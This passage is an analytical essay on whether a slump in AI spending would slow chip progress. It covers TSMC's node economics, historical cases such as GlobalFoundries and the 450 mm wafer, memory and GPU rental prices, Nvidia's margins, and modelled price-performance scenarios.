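Suppose development costs $24 billion, each 50,000 wafers of monthly capacity costs $28 billion, and the fabs run full for five years. With AI demand, 250,000 wafers a month is a reasonable capacity to assume. N2 capacity should reach about 90,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026, and TSMC plans to expand N2 and A16 together by 70% a year through 2028, according to Borecraft's *TSMC is ramping 2nm at five fab phases in year one* (2026).

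N3 is a rough guide to the market without AI. TweakTown reports that N3 capacity should reach about 180,000 wafers a month in late 2026. AI-related chips take just under 60% of N3 output, according to SemiAnalysis estimates reported by The Decoder. The other 40% or so is about 72,000 wafers a month, which the table rounds to 75,000.

| Market | Wafers a month | Margin per wafer | Total margin | Development and fabs | Surplus |
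|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With AI | 250,000 | $20,000 | $300 billion | $164 billion | $136 billion |
| Without AI | 75,000 | $20,000 | $90 billion | $66 billion | $24 billion |
| Without AI, lower prices | 75,000 | $15,000 | $68 billion | $66 billion | $2 billion |
| One fab, lower prices | 50,000 | $15,000 | $45 billion | $52 billion | –$7 billion |

The node is very profitable with AI demand and probably still pays for itself without it, but the surplus disappears if customers also negotiate lower prices. At a margin of $20,000 per wafer, the node needs a market of at least 37,500 wafers a month to pay for itself. At $15,000, it needs about 71,000.

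The table treats a dollar spent in 2027 as equal to a dollar earned in 2035. If investors want a 10% yearly return, and TSMC spends the research money three years before launch and the fab money one year before, the minimum at a $20,000 margin rises from 37,500 to about 94,000 wafers a month. That is more than the market without AI. But this estimate assumes five years of production, which is short for a node. N7 has been in production for eight years and still brings in 10% of TSMC's wafer revenue. With eight full years of production, the minimum falls to about 44,000.

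TSMC's gross margin is 66%, so it could lose about two thirds of its sales before its gross profit disappeared, even if none of its production costs fell with output. Creative Strategies says that fabs lose money below 75% to 80% utilization, but on the same assumption that would be true of a company with a gross margin of 20% to 25%. A new node has a lower margin at first. TSMC expected N3 to reach the company's average margin only in 2026, more than three years after launch, according to Statementdog's *台積電 ADR (TSM) 2025 Q3 法說會逐字稿*.

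TSMC has already spent most of the research money for A14. It plans trial production in 2027, and by then it will only have to consider whether new fabs would pay for themselves, which takes a margin of about $9,300 per wafer if they run full. TSMC would therefore almost certainly finish A14 even in a slump, though it might build fewer fabs for it. It could still reverse its decision about the node after A14.

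### GlobalFoundries leaves the race

In August 2018 the foundry GlobalFoundries stopped developing its 7 nm process, a few months before customers were due to finish their first designs for it. *GlobalFoundries Stops All 7nm Development* (Shilov and Cutress, 2018) reports that the company's chief technology officer, Gary Patton, gave financial reasons and denied that the technology had failed. GlobalFoundries had one leading-edge fab, with a capacity of 60,000 wafers a month. To compete with TSMC and Samsung, it needed more capacity and further nodes, which would have required another $10 billion to $15 billion from its owner, the Abu Dhabi investment company Mubadala. Mubadala had already spent over $20 billion in ten years without making GlobalFoundries profitable.

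The new investment would have equaled about two years of GlobalFoundries' revenue. A $28 billion fab equals less than two months of TSMC's current revenue, and would equal about three months if TSMC lost all its AI sales.

Patton's account may be a little generous to his engineers. The 7 nm schedule had slipped, and AMD, the company's main customer, had already designed its first 7 nm product for TSMC. Losing that product's volume worsened the economics, so the technical and financial reasons are hard to separate.

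There was no slump at the time. GlobalFoundries (2018) said in its announcement that demand for semiconductors had "never been higher" but that fewer customers were designing for the newest nodes. It also dropped its research on 5 nm and 3 nm. The frontier kept advancing because TSMC had started volume production of N7 a few months earlier. If TSMC stopped today, only Samsung and Intel would be close enough to take over.

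### The 450 mm wafer

The whole chip industry abandoned the move from 300 mm to 450 mm wafers, which have 2.25 times the area. Supporters expected the larger wafers to cut costs by 30%, according to *Is 450mm Dead In The Water?* (LaPedus, 2014). Cadence cites a cost model that put the saving at 20% to 25%, which would still have given chipmakers 25% to 33% more silicon for the same processing cost.

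Equipment companies would have had to develop the machines for 450 mm wafers, and they had little to gain because a chipmaker needs fewer machines if each one processes larger wafers. *What Happened To 450mm?*, by LaPedus, Sperling and Derbyshire, quotes Dave Hemker of the equipment maker Lam Research as saying he would be investing "to cut my market size in half". Only Intel, TSMC and Samsung were pushing for the larger wafers, and memory makers told suppliers they would never adopt them. Lam would also have had to keep improving its 300 mm machines for everyone else.

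TSMC also had a competitive reason. In an oral history summarized by SemiWiki, its former research chief, Shang-yi Chiang, recalls advising Morris Chang in 2013 to drop the 450mm project because it would have occupied too many of TSMC's researchers, while Intel and Samsung were larger and could spare the staff. Chiang saw larger wafers as a way for big companies to put smaller ones at a disadvantage. *No Sign of 450mm on the Horizon* (McGrath, 2017) reports that Intel pulled back in 2014 and that the industry's joint research program ended in 2016.

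So a technology that could save a lot of money can still fail if too few companies would buy it. An AI slump could cause future equipment to fail in this way by reducing the number of customers, or the number of machines each one needs. But the 450 mm wafer would have affected only the cost of silicon, and density kept improving without it.

### When customers pay for the research

Chipmakers can also pay for a supplier's research directly. In July 2012 ASML invited its largest customers to help fund EUV and 450 mm machines (ASML 2012). Intel committed €829 million, of which €553 million was for 450 mm and the rest for EUV. TSMC and Samsung joined in August, bringing the total to €1.38 billion over five years.

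The three companies also bought 23% of ASML for €3.85 billion, but ASML passed that money on to its other shareholders. The research funding came to €276 million a year, more than half of what ASML had spent on R&D in 2009. Every chipmaker, including those that hadn't helped fund the research, could buy the resulting machines.

Chiang, then still at TSMC, said the funding would help control wafer costs and protect "the economic viability of Moore's law", according to ASML. He turned against 450 mm wafers within a year. ASML later stopped its 450 mm work, but the EUV machines reached production. Fudzilla reports that Intel's money for the 450 mm work could go to other projects.

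The program makes ASML less likely to have to abandon a machine its customers want. In a slump, TSMC could still repeat its 2012 contribution of about €275 million many times over from its cash reserves. But the three customers might not all agree on what to fund, since they didn't agree about 450 mm wafers.

### High-NA EUV and the price of waiting

High-NA EUV machines print finer patterns than ASML's ordinary EUV machines and cost over €350 million each. In April 2026, a senior TSMC executive said High-NA machines were too expensive and existing machines were good enough (TechNode, 2026). Wei told shareholders in June that TSMC had bought High-NA machines for research but wouldn't use them in production yet (TechNews, *台積電股東會》魏哲家：台積電已購入 High-NA EUV 進行研發，只是暫不投入量產*, 2026).

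TSMC now plans to use high-NA EUV machines in high-volume production from 2030. Bits&Chips reports that Samsung has chosen the same year and that Intel plans to use them for a process due in 2028. The machines already work, and ten are running at four customers, according to *High NA EUV chips near production, but economics will be the pacemaker* (Huang, 2026).

Even with the strongest demand in its history, TSMC is waiting to adopt High-NA machines, so a shortage of money can't be the reason. It compares their cost with the cost of doing the same job on machines it already has, and the result depends on volume. If a €350 million machine lasts five years and makes a million exposures a year, the machine alone costs €70 per exposure. At half the volume, it costs €140. A slump could therefore delay adoption past 2030 even if TSMC could easily afford the machines.

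AI also creates some of the need for the machines. ASML and TSMC (2026) expect more chip layers to need High-NA, mainly because of the complex transistors that AI chips require. They are also leading a move to larger photomasks, the plates that carry a chip's pattern. High-NA machines print a smaller area at a time, so a large accelerator die needs two exposures that line up exactly, while a phone chip fits in one. Larger masks would remove that problem and lower costs, and the companies aim to have machines that use them in production by 2033. Without AI customers, there would be less reason to develop these machines.

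### Could phones pay?

Phone sales paid for several earlier nodes. According to SemiAnalysis, Apple's manufacturing purchase commitments grew from $8.7 billion in 2010 to $71 billion in 2022, and for over a decade no other company could pay in advance for new capacity on that scale. Apple paid TSMC more than $23 billion in 2025, almost three times TSMC's R&D budget.

TSMC's revenue from phones has almost doubled since 2020. Phones' share of its total revenue fell from 46% to 21% over that time only because other sales grew faster. The total was about $45 billion in 2020, roughly the same as TSMC's revenue in a single quarter now.

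Phone chips also still move to new nodes first. TrendForce's *Earnings Call Preview* (2026) names Apple, AMD, MediaTek and Qualcomm as N2's major customers, and three of the four mainly want it for phones or other consumer devices. SemiAnalysis estimates Apple's share of N2 at 48%. Most AI accelerators are only now moving to N3, according to SemiAnalysis, though part of AMD's next accelerator uses N2. In 2025, the four largest designers of AI chips used only about 12% of the world's 3 nm to 5 nm output, according to Epoch AI. AI's 60% share of N3 in 2026 is much higher because it covers a later year and a single node, and because it includes processors and networking chips for AI data centers. Phones therefore help TSMC launch a node, and AI buyers fill its capacity for years afterward. Without AI, a new node would still have its first customers, but TSMC would earn less from it later.

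Tom's Hardware calculates that about 586 of Apple's phone chips fit on a wafer, or about 500 after defects. If companies sold 300 million phones a year with chips from the newest node, they would need about 50,000 wafers a month. That is the output of one fab, the case that loses $7 billion in the table. Phone makers could cover the loss by paying about $2,300 more per wafer, or less than $5 per phone. If TSMC needed a 10% return and the fab earned nothing after five years, phone makers would have to pay about $23 more per phone.

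On a $1,000 phone, $23 is a small amount, but buyers may not notice what they get for it. If the price of a wafer rises from $20,000 to $30,000, the cost of each phone chip rises from $40 to $60. For the extra $20, the phone gets a somewhat faster chip or longer battery life. An AI company can calculate how much the same improvement saves in electricity or earns in extra output, and the higher wafer price adds perhaps $500 to the cost of an accelerator that sells for more than $30,000.

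Kumar's claim that customers outside AI won't pay more is probably right for cheap phones and too strong for expensive ones. TSMC's managers said in January 2026 that demand for high-end phones and PCs was holding up despite expensive memory, according to Statementdog's *台積電 ADR (TSM) 2025 Q4 法說會逐字稿*. 张 reports that Wei said in October that more customers were helping to develop A14 than had helped with N2 at the same stage. Phone makers may be planning for A14 partly because their competitors are. If TSMC delayed the node after A14, every phone maker would have to wait, so none would lose sales to a rival with a better chip.

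Phone makers would be much less likely to pay for features that mainly help AI chips. One such feature is backside power delivery, which moves a chip's power wiring to the back of the wafer and leaves more room for signal wiring on the front. It is most useful in large chips that draw a lot of power. TSMC has separated it from the basic node, so phone makers don't have to buy it. The basic node, A14, is due in 2028, and A12, which adds backside power delivery, is due in 2029. In an AI slump, TSMC could delay A12 and still sell A14 to phone makers.

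Advanced packaging depends on AI even more. Epoch AI estimates that the four largest AI chip designers used over 90% of the world's 2025 capacity for CoWoS, TSMC's method of mounting processors and HBM side by side. TSMC's phone-chip customers would have little use for ever larger packages. Much of the recent gain in accelerators came from joining dies together, so a slump in AI spending could hurt AI chips more through packaging than through transistor density.

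### How the cycle could reverse

Thompson and Spanuth describe the history of computing as a cycle in which chip sales paid for better chips, and better chips attracted more buyers. They argue that the cycle can also run backward. If chips improve more slowly, people replace their devices less often, chipmakers earn less, and the next improvement becomes harder to finance. Between 2014 and 2018, the average time before Americans replaced their phones rose from 23 months to 31.

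Thompson and Spanuth found that the cost of a leading-edge fab, including process development, rose 13% a year while chip sales grew 5%. At those rates, fixed costs' share of revenue doubles about every nine and a half years. Companies coped by taking over the customers of rivals that quit. The number of companies with a leading-edge fab fell from 25 in 2002–03 to four by 2014–16, so the average market share of the remaining companies grew about 14% a year. That growth can't continue once only one company is left, which Thompson and Spanuth projected would happen between 2026 and 2032 if the trends held. They expected chipmakers to slow the release of new nodes before then.

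New nodes have become less frequent. Intel moved from a two-year to a three-year cycle in 2016, and the gap between TSMC's nodes has grown from two years to three. But TSMC, Samsung and Intel all remain at the leading edge, partly because AI made the market grow much faster than 5% a year. In the break-even example, a market of 75,000 wafers a month could support two equal companies at best, and only one if margins fell to $15,000. An AI slump could therefore bring back the pressure that Thompson and Spanuth described.

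Two parts of their argument look weaker now. They measured the slowdown in processors with the official price index, which probably missed much of the improvement after 2004. Many of the experts they interviewed doubted that going beyond 7 nm would be worth the cost, but TSMC launched N5 in 2020 and N3 in late 2022. AI companies were not yet major customers, so AI spending can't explain why those doubts were wrong.

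A shrinking market also doesn't have to set off a downward spiral. Suppose that R&D falls by 0.2% for each 1% fall in the market, and that progress slows by 0.4% for each 1% fall in R&D. Progress then slows by 0.08% for each 1% fall in the market. Suppose also that the market then shrinks by as much as progress slows. An initial fall of 30% slows progress by 2.4%, which shrinks the market by another 2.4 percentage points, and then by another 0.2. The total fall is about 32.6%, only 2.6 points more than the initial fall.

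It could add much more if the market fell below the size that pays for a node. TSMC would then probably delay the node before canceling it, since a delay gives the previous node more time to earn money. If each node adds 20% to density, density rises 6.3% a year with a new node every three years, 4.7% with one every four years, and 3.1% with one every six years.

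## How a slump changes the price buyers pay

A slump in AI spending could make computation cheaper even while it slowed research. AI chips now sell for about four times what they cost to make, and memory has become far more expensive in a year, so prices could fall even if production costs did not. The last premise of the argument for dependence is that slower technical progress means smaller yearly gains in price-performance. That would hold if chip prices always followed production costs, but it may fail in a slump.

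### Memory and foundry prices in the boom

Contract prices for DRAM rose about 80% in the second quarter of 2026, 40% in the third and 20% in the fourth, according to estimates in 东方财富网's *机构：预估Q4 DRAM合约价环比涨20%* (2026). Together, these increases would triple the price in nine months. TrendForce forecasts a smaller fourth-quarter rise of 10% to 15% for conventional DRAM, and a rise of 15% to 20% for NAND flash, according to Evertiq's *AI keeps memory prices climbing in Q4 as consumer demand weakens* (2026).

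Many buyers pay less than these figures suggest. DRAM makers' revenue rose 24.5% in the third quarter, to $192.6 billion, according to 第一财经's *机构：北美CSP追加订单驱动，第三季度DRAM产业营收季增24.5%* (2026). If every buyer had paid 40% more, shipments would have fallen by about a tenth. More likely, long-term contracts, which now cap the price on nearly half of purchases, limited the increase for many buyers.

Memory now accounts for much of what AI buyers spend. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar; DRAM and NAND Flash to Account for 68%* (2026) estimates that memory makes up 47% of the large cloud companies' capex in 2026 and will make up 68% in 2027. TrendForce expects their total capex to grow 50% in 2027, so their spending on everything except memory would fall by about 9%. Prices of PC graphics cards also rose 35% in three months, according to TechSpot's *GPU Prices Are Spiraling Out of Control* (2026).

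Foundry prices have risen much less. In *AI Value Capture*, Nishball, Patel and Cheang (2026) describe prices for TSMC's N3 node as "relatively stable", even though they expected demand to exceed N3 capacity in the second half of 2026. They think TSMC could charge far more but prefers steady prices, which protect its profits in downturns. If so, TSMC's prices include little scarcity premium, and a slump would make wafers only slightly cheaper. Foundry prices also fell slowly in 2009.

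### GPU rents since 2023

Rents for Nvidia's H100 fell for two years during the boom and then rose. The table shows dollars per GPU-hour from SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*. The index combines prices from many clouds and gives the largest clouds more weight.

| Period | Composite index | One-year contract |
|---|---|---|
| Second half of 2023 | $6.62 | $2.65–3.30 |
| Second quarter of 2024 | $4.77 | $2.20–2.50 |
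| Fourth quarter of 2024 | $3.91 | $1.90–2.10 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | $3.34 | $1.80–2.10 |
| October 2025 | $2.84 | $1.45–1.95 |
| March 2026 | $2.80 | $2.00–2.70 |

The rental price composite fell 57% between late 2023 and October 2025, while the price of a new H100 fell only about 13%. AI spending was growing quickly throughout, so a slump didn't cause the fall in rents. Cloud providers were adding chips, and newer chips made the H100 less attractive.

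The price of one-year contracts then rose about 40% by April 2026, and H100s for rent without a contract had sold out by February. In September, an H100 cost $3.28 an hour on the trading platform Ornn, up from $2.69 a month earlier, according to 정 (2026), *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*. Companies that couldn't get enough newer Nvidia chips were reportedly renting old ones instead.

The gap between these indexes can be larger than the change in rents over a month. In mid-October, H100 transactions averaged $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026).

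In late November the market for the newest chips began to loosen. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a "sudden overhang of supply". SpaceX, which rents out some of its AI data centers, cut its hourly price for Blackwell chips from $15.50 to about $11, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. But only some rents fell. In the week to 28 November, the price of renting a B300 fell 5.7% to $10.85 an hour, while the price of renting a B200 rose 4.7% to $9.52, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026).

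张 reports that H100 rents were still almost 60% higher than a year earlier, even though Nvidia's shares had lost nearly half their value since October. One suggested explanation is tighter credit. A company that can't borrow to buy new chips may rent old ones, so tighter credit could raise rents for a while before weaker demand lowers them.

### What a lower Nvidia margin is worth

Gross margin determines how far a chip's price is above its production cost:

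price = production cost ÷ (1 − gross margin)

A chip sells for four times its cost at a 75% margin and twice its cost at a 50% margin, so a fall from 75% to 50% halves the price if the cost stays the same. At the long-run trend of 1.4 times a year, technical progress takes about two years to halve the price of a given level of performance.

Chips are only part of a data center's cost, though. In an estimate that Nesov used, a one-gigawatt data center costs about $50 billion, of which $22 billion goes to Nvidia. Halving Nvidia's prices would save $11 billion, or 22% of the total, which is equivalent to about nine months of progress.

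| Nvidia's gross margin falls from 75% to | Fall in chip price | Equivalent progress at 1.4 times a year | Fall in data center cost | Equivalent progress at 1.4 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 29% | 1 year | 13% | 5 months |
| 50% | 50% | 2 years | 22% | 9 months |
| 25% | 67% | 3.3 years | 29% | 12 months |
| 0% | 75% | 4.1 years | 33% | 14 months |

A 22% price cut gives buyers the equivalent of about nine months of progress, which would outweigh the likely harm from lower research spending for years. If revenue halved across the chip industry, technical progress would slow by about 5% to 18% on mid-range assumptions. A slowdown of that size would take between 4 and 15 years to cancel the price cut, as long as Nvidia's margin stayed at 50%.

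However, Nvidia's margin can also fall for reasons that don't make chips cheaper for buyers, such as more expensive memory or write-downs of unsold chips.

### Where the data center figures come from

Nesov's figures come from *TPUv7* (Patel, Xie and Nishball, 2025), SemiAnalysis's research on Google's TPUs. The $22 billion is Nvidia's part of the $34 billion spent on computing equipment, and most of the other $16 billion goes to buildings and power systems. Geopolitechs' *Are TPUs beating GPUs?* gives almost the same share, with GPUs at 43% of the capital cost of a one-gigawatt site.

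Equipment costs have since risen slightly. In May 2026, Nishball and colleagues put server costs at $37.4 per watt for Nvidia's GB300 and $38.1 for Vera Rubin, or about $38 billion per gigawatt. If buildings still cost $16 billion and Nvidia's share of the equipment cost hasn't changed, Nvidia now gets about $25 billion of the $54 billion total. Cutting its margin to 50% would then make the data center 23% cheaper instead of 22%.

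Memory prices have risen a lot since May, so these figures are probably already too low. Nvidia can also earn a margin on the memory it resells. Nishball and colleagues expected Nvidia to pay about $10 per gigabyte for the ordinary memory in a Vera Rubin system and thought it could reasonably charge a 60% margin, which would make the customer's price $25. If Nvidia's cost fell to $5 and it kept the same percentage margin, the customer's price would fall by $12.50, more than the memory originally cost Nvidia.

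### The exchange under Nesov's post

Nesov had projected computing power from spending and price-performance. A commenter preferred to estimate it from the supply of chips:

computing power = performance per chip area × chip area produced × share of chips in one system

The commenter expected performance per area to grow 1.2 times a year and chip production 1.3 times, which multiply to about 1.56. He suggested that Nesov's figure of 1.4 was lower partly because it held profit margins fixed, whereas he expected them to collapse when investment slows. He accepted that margins could collapse only once.

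Nesov replied that avoidable margins were at most about 60% of the cost of a training system. To get this upper limit, he estimated that a large H100 system costs about $49,000 per chip, including $33,800 for the server, and assumed that 90% of the server's price was profit. Removing the margins would cut 2.8 years from the roughly 22 that he expected the next 2,000-fold increase to take.

Both assumptions are generous. Nvidia's margin is closer to 75%, and the server contains parts from other companies. In a later exchange, Nesov put Nvidia's margin at only about 25% of a data center's cost. His figures imply 33%, since a 75% margin on $22 billion is $16.5 billion, out of a total of $50 billion.

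The later exchange was about the forecast that shrinking Nvidia margins would improve price-performance fourfold by 2045. Nesov didn't think Nvidia's margin would fall to zero, but even if it did, the whole data center would get only 1.5 times cheaper. Over 20 years, that would add about 2% a year to price-performance, rather than the 7% a fourfold gain implies.

Lower margins also can't explain much of the original disagreement, because over 20 years, growth of 1.56 times a year produces almost nine times as much computing power as growth of 1.4 times. The two forecasts nearly matched once Nesov allowed spending to grow an average of 1.1 times a year, since 1.1 × 1.4 is 1.54. He expected that average to include a painful bust in the early 2030s, followed by faster growth from a lower base.

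The gain can't keep repeating because it uses up Nvidia's margin. After a fall in margin from 75% to 50%, Nvidia could halve its prices only once more before it was selling at cost. Nesov added that if margins fall early, the fast period of AI scaling ends at a higher peak, which makes the slowdown afterward look worse.

Competition may deliver some of the gain without a slump by forcing down Nvidia's margin. In that case, a slump would only bring the price cut forward. Google pays Broadcom, which helps design its TPUs, a much smaller markup than Nvidia charges. Patel and colleagues estimate that a TPU costs Google about 44% less to own and run than a GB200 costs its owner. The TPU's peak speed is only about 10% lower. Customers who rent TPUs from Google can still save up to 30%. SemiAnalysis found that, at one typical speed, Google's newest TPU produces 50.4% more text per dollar than Nvidia's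 B200. The total cost of running a B200 would have to fall by a third to match that.

### Whether Nvidia would cut its prices

A fall in AI spending would affect Nvidia's prices through the rents that cloud companies charge for its chips. A cloud company buys chips if it expects the rent to earn a high enough return. Nishball and colleagues calculate that a cloud company must charge at least $4.92 an hour for each Vera Rubin GPU to earn the 15.6% annual return typical of GB300 projects. The most it could charge is about $12.25 an hour, because above that price customers would get more computation per dollar by renting a GB300.

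On May's figures, GB300 rents could fall by about 60% before cloud providers needed a discount on Vera Rubin. Nvidia might have to offer one sooner, because in a slump lenders would want higher returns and cloud providers would struggle to keep their chips in use. But a mild fall in demand might reduce cloud providers' profits without changing Nvidia's prices.

Nvidia could also give discounts that don't appear in its prices. Patel and colleagues argue that it invests in AI labs partly to avoid cutting prices, which would lower its reported margin and alarm investors. They estimate that OpenAI saved about 30% on its Nvidia chips through such investment, without using any TPUs. During a slump, these hidden discounts could lower the largest customers' costs without helping small buyers.

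### Cheaper memory

A fall in memory prices could help buyers as much as a cut in Nvidia's margin. If memory is 47% of what cloud companies spend, halving its price would save them 23.5%. If prices returned to where they were before the increases of the last three quarters, the saving would be about 31%, worth more than a year of progress. Nvidia's products contain memory, so these savings partly overlap with those from a lower Nvidia margin and can't simply be added to them. The 47% also includes memory for ordinary servers, as well as AI servers.

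Memory makers are much more likely than Nvidia to cut prices quickly, as they did in late 2022. But Nvidia has already promised to buy a large amount of memory. If its contracts fix the price as well as the quantity, Nvidia would keep paying boom prices for several years, and rivals that buy memory on the open market could undercut it.

### Unsold and used chips

Companies that bought or rented too much hardware would add to the supply. Brokers say some AI startups are already trying to rent out servers they don't need, according to The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need*. Many smaller AI clouds have borrowed heavily, and The Information's *Neocloud Shakeout Looms, and Nvidia Has a Lot to Lose* questions how many of them the market can support.

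Lichtenberg and Kumar (2026), in *The AI economy could crash on mounting chip costs*, warn that forced sales could spread. Many of the loans use chips as collateral. If a borrower defaults, the lender sells the chips, which lowers the value of the chips securing the other loans and may cause more defaults.

Prices could fall a lot in a slump. A new H100 at $26,000 provides about 38 billion FP16 operations per second per dollar, and a B300 at $55,000 provides 41 billion. If a lender sold used H100s for $8,000, they would provide 124 billion, about three times as much as the B300. Older chips use more electricity for the same work, which would reduce this advantage, but it could still be large for a buyer with spare power and space.

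A large glut of used chips would make computation cheaper, but it would also reduce sales of new chips and so deepen the fall in revenue that threatens research. The world's 8-bit AI computing capacity recently grew 2.6 times in a year, so about 62% of it was less than a year old. If owners offered a fifth of the total for sale, new chips would face competition from used capacity equal to about a third of what was added in the past year.

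Graphics cards went through a smaller glut in 2022. Cryptocurrency prices collapsed, and in September Ethereum, the main currency people mined with graphics cards, switched to a system that doesn't need mining. Miners sold their cards just as demand for PCs was falling. Nvidia's gaming revenue dropped 44% in the quarter to July, and the company's gross margin fell to 43.5%.

Most of that fall in margin came from about $1.3 billion of charges for excess inventory and purchase commitments. Without the charges, the margin would have been about 63%, only slightly below the previous quarter's. Buyers found bargains among used and leftover cards, but Nvidia launched its next generation at higher prices. The RTX 4080 cost $1,199 that November, while the RTX 3080 had cost $699 two years earlier. The AI boom soon gave Nvidia another market. Nvidia might not have another market to turn to after an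 AI slump, so this case probably understates how far its margin could fall.

### Cuts and rebounds

Low prices also cause suppliers to cut back. The memory makers' cuts in 2023 contributed to the shortage of 2026.

Suppliers can also hold back output when prices are high. *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%* (Han, 2026) reports that leading manufacturers are restricting shipments and that industry sources expect supply to shrink by 30% to 50% for two or three quarters. TrendForce expects total shipments to keep growing, so the shortage may mainly affect customers without long-term contracts.

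TrendForce forecasts that DRAM prices will rise more slowly in 2027 but not fall. It expects increases of 5% to 10% in the first quarter, 3% to 8% in the second, and 0% to 5% in each of the last two, according to EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026). Prices would end the year 8% to 31% higher. An AI slump would probably make this forecast wrong, but the forecast gives memory makers a reason to build capacity now, and that capacity would add to a later glut.

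GPU rents can rebound too. When rents are too low to earn a normal return, cloud providers stop adding chips, so supply is fixed when demand next rises, and rents go up. H100 rents recovered within months after October 2025, even though the chip was already three years old.

Suppliers that go bankrupt in a slump can't compete for buyers when demand recovers. Qimonda's failure in 2009 left fewer memory makers to compete on price, and a long AI slump could likewise reduce the number of AI clouds and smaller rivals to Nvidia. Nvidia might then recover its margin, and buyers would lose the price cut the slump had brought, while any damage to research would remain.

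After a slump, prices can rebound above their original level. Suppose memory is 47% of a system's cost, its price halves in a slump, and supplier cuts later push it to 50% above its original level. A system that cost $100 million would fall to $76.5 million and then rise to $123.5 million. That 61% rise would cancel about 17 months of technical progress, so a company that waited until after the slump to buy could get less computation for its money than at the bottom, even with better chips.

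## What a short slump, a plateau and a collapse would each do to price-performance

If price-performance keeps growing by a factor of 1.4 a year, a dollar will buy 5.4 times as much computation after five years and about 29 times as much after ten. A slump would change these figures by slowing research and, separately, by changing what sellers charge.

The scenario figures below are original calculations, not published forecasts. They apply the research equation to all of price-performance, although the long-run figure for research growth comes from transistor density alone. The ten years start when a change in research first reaches products, which takes about two years for chip designs and longer for nodes. A buyer "a year behind trend" gets the computation per dollar that the trend would have delivered a year earlier, which is 29% less than the trend would deliver now.

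### A short slump

Suppose that research spending falls to half its normal level for two years and then returns to its old path. Technology then advances at 0.5^λ of its usual rate for two years, where λ is the research elasticity:

delay = 2 × (1 − 0.5^λ) years

| Research elasticity (λ) | Lasting delay | Gain after five years | Gain after ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| No slump | None | 5.4 times | 29 times |
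| 0.14 | 2 months | 5.1 times | 27 times |
| 0.4 | 6 months | 4.6 times | 25 times |
| 1 | 12 months | 3.8 times | 21 times |

The delay lasts because a restored budget pays for the usual yearly progress but not for the work that companies skipped. They could make up some of that work by spending more than usual afterward.

Halving research is a pessimistic assumption. If R&D falls 0.7% for each 1% fall in revenue, as Nvidia's growth during the boom suggests, revenue would have to fall 63% before research halved. If R&D falls only 0.2%, which is closer to what happened in earlier downturns, revenue would have to fall 97%. If revenue halves for two years and λ is 0.4, progress is delayed by one to four months.

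A six-month research delay would not be visible in the price data, because yearly gains vary so much. According to Epoch AI, chips bought in 2024 gave 23% more performance per dollar than those bought in 2023, and chips bought in 2025 gave 91% more than those bought in 2024. The date of a single Nvidia launch affects any given year's gain more than a six-month delay would.

### A plateau

On a plateau, research spending stays constant while further progress keeps getting harder. After *t* years, the technology has advanced by this many years of normal progress:

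ln(1 + λ × gS × t) ÷ (λ × gS)

Here gS is the rate at which research had to grow before the plateau to keep progress steady. The table uses 6.7% a year, the long-run figure for transistor density, and 15% a year, which is close to the recent growth of TSMC's R&D budget.

| Research elasticity (λ) | Ten-year gain, research had grown 6.7% a year | Ten-year gain, research had grown 15% a year |
|---|---|---|
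| 0.14 | 25 times (0.4 years behind trend) | 21 times (0.9 years behind) |
| 0.4 | 20 times (1.1 years behind) | 14 times (2.2 years behind) |
| 1 | 13 times (2.3 years behind) | 8 times (3.9 years behind) |

Raising earlier research growth from 6.7% to 15% roughly doubles the delay. If that growth were 65%, Nvidia's latest figure, and λ were 1, price-performance would improve only about threefold in ten years, close to what Todd feared. But past progress doesn't seem to have needed research growth that fast.

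Research spending could also keep growing while chip spending is flat. Nvidia spends roughly 7% of its revenue on R&D. If its sales stayed flat and its R&D grew 15% a year, R&D would take up about 27% of revenue after ten years, still far below its gross margin. Shareholders might object, but a company with strong rivals would have a good reason to keep increasing R&D. Nvidia could afford to raise R&D's share of sales for a long time, whereas Todd assumes that share stays fixed.

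### A collapse

In a collapse, the market for leading-edge chips becomes too small to pay for the next node on time. TSMC would almost certainly still finish A14, so the node at risk is the one after it, which would arrive around 2031 if TSMC keeps to three-year gaps. Suppose that this node is late, that later nodes slip by the same amount, and that each node adds 20% to density. If chip design and area per dollar keep improving as before, then:

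price-performance relative to trend = 1.2^(−delay in years ÷ 3)

A two-year postponement leaves buyers with 11% less computation per dollar than the trend would, which puts them about four months behind. A three-year postponement leaves them with 17% less, which puts them about seven months behind. Over ten years, computation per dollar grows 26-fold in the first case and 24-fold in the second.

The loss is small because density now grows only about 6% a year. If it grew 25% a year, as one commenter on Nesov's post estimated, a two-year postponement would put buyers 16 months behind trend and a three-year postponement would put them two years behind.

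The loss would also reach accelerators late. If Nvidia keeps adopting nodes about three years after they enter production, a node due in 2031 would have reached its accelerators around 2034, and a postponement would move that to 2036 or 2037.

Assuming that design continues undisturbed through a collapse is optimistic. Suppose research on everything except density also halves for five years, on top of a three-year node delay. If λ is 0.4, buyers end up about 18 months behind trend, and price-performance improves 17-fold over ten years. If λ is 1, they end up about 31 months behind, and the improvement is 12-fold.

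### When lower prices outweigh slower progress

If Nvidia's gross margin fell from 75% to 50%, a whole data center would cost about 22% less, which is worth nine months of progress. The table compares that saving with the delay in each scenario after ten years. The plateau rows assume that research had been growing 6.7% a year.

| Scenario | Delay from slower progress | Position if the price cut lasts | Position if prices return to normal |
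|---|---|---|---|
| Short slump, λ = 0.4 | 6 months | 3 months ahead of trend | 6 months behind |
| Short slump, λ = 1 | 12 months | 3 months behind | 12 months behind |
| Plateau, λ = 0.4 | 14 months | 5 months behind | 14 months behind |
| Plateau, λ = 1 | 28 months | 19 months behind | 28 months behind |
| Collapse, node three years late | 7 months | 2 months ahead | 7 months behind |
| Collapse, other research also halved for five years, λ = 0.4 | 18 months | 9 months behind | 18 months behind |

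In every scenario, buyers at first get better price-performance than the trend, because prices fall before research cuts reach products. On a plateau with a lasting price cut, they stay ahead of the trend for about eight years if λ is 0.4 and about five if λ is 1. But a plateau would probably put less pressure on Nvidia than a slump. If Nvidia's margin fell only to 65%, buyers would stay ahead for about six years if λ is 0.4 and about four if λ is 1.

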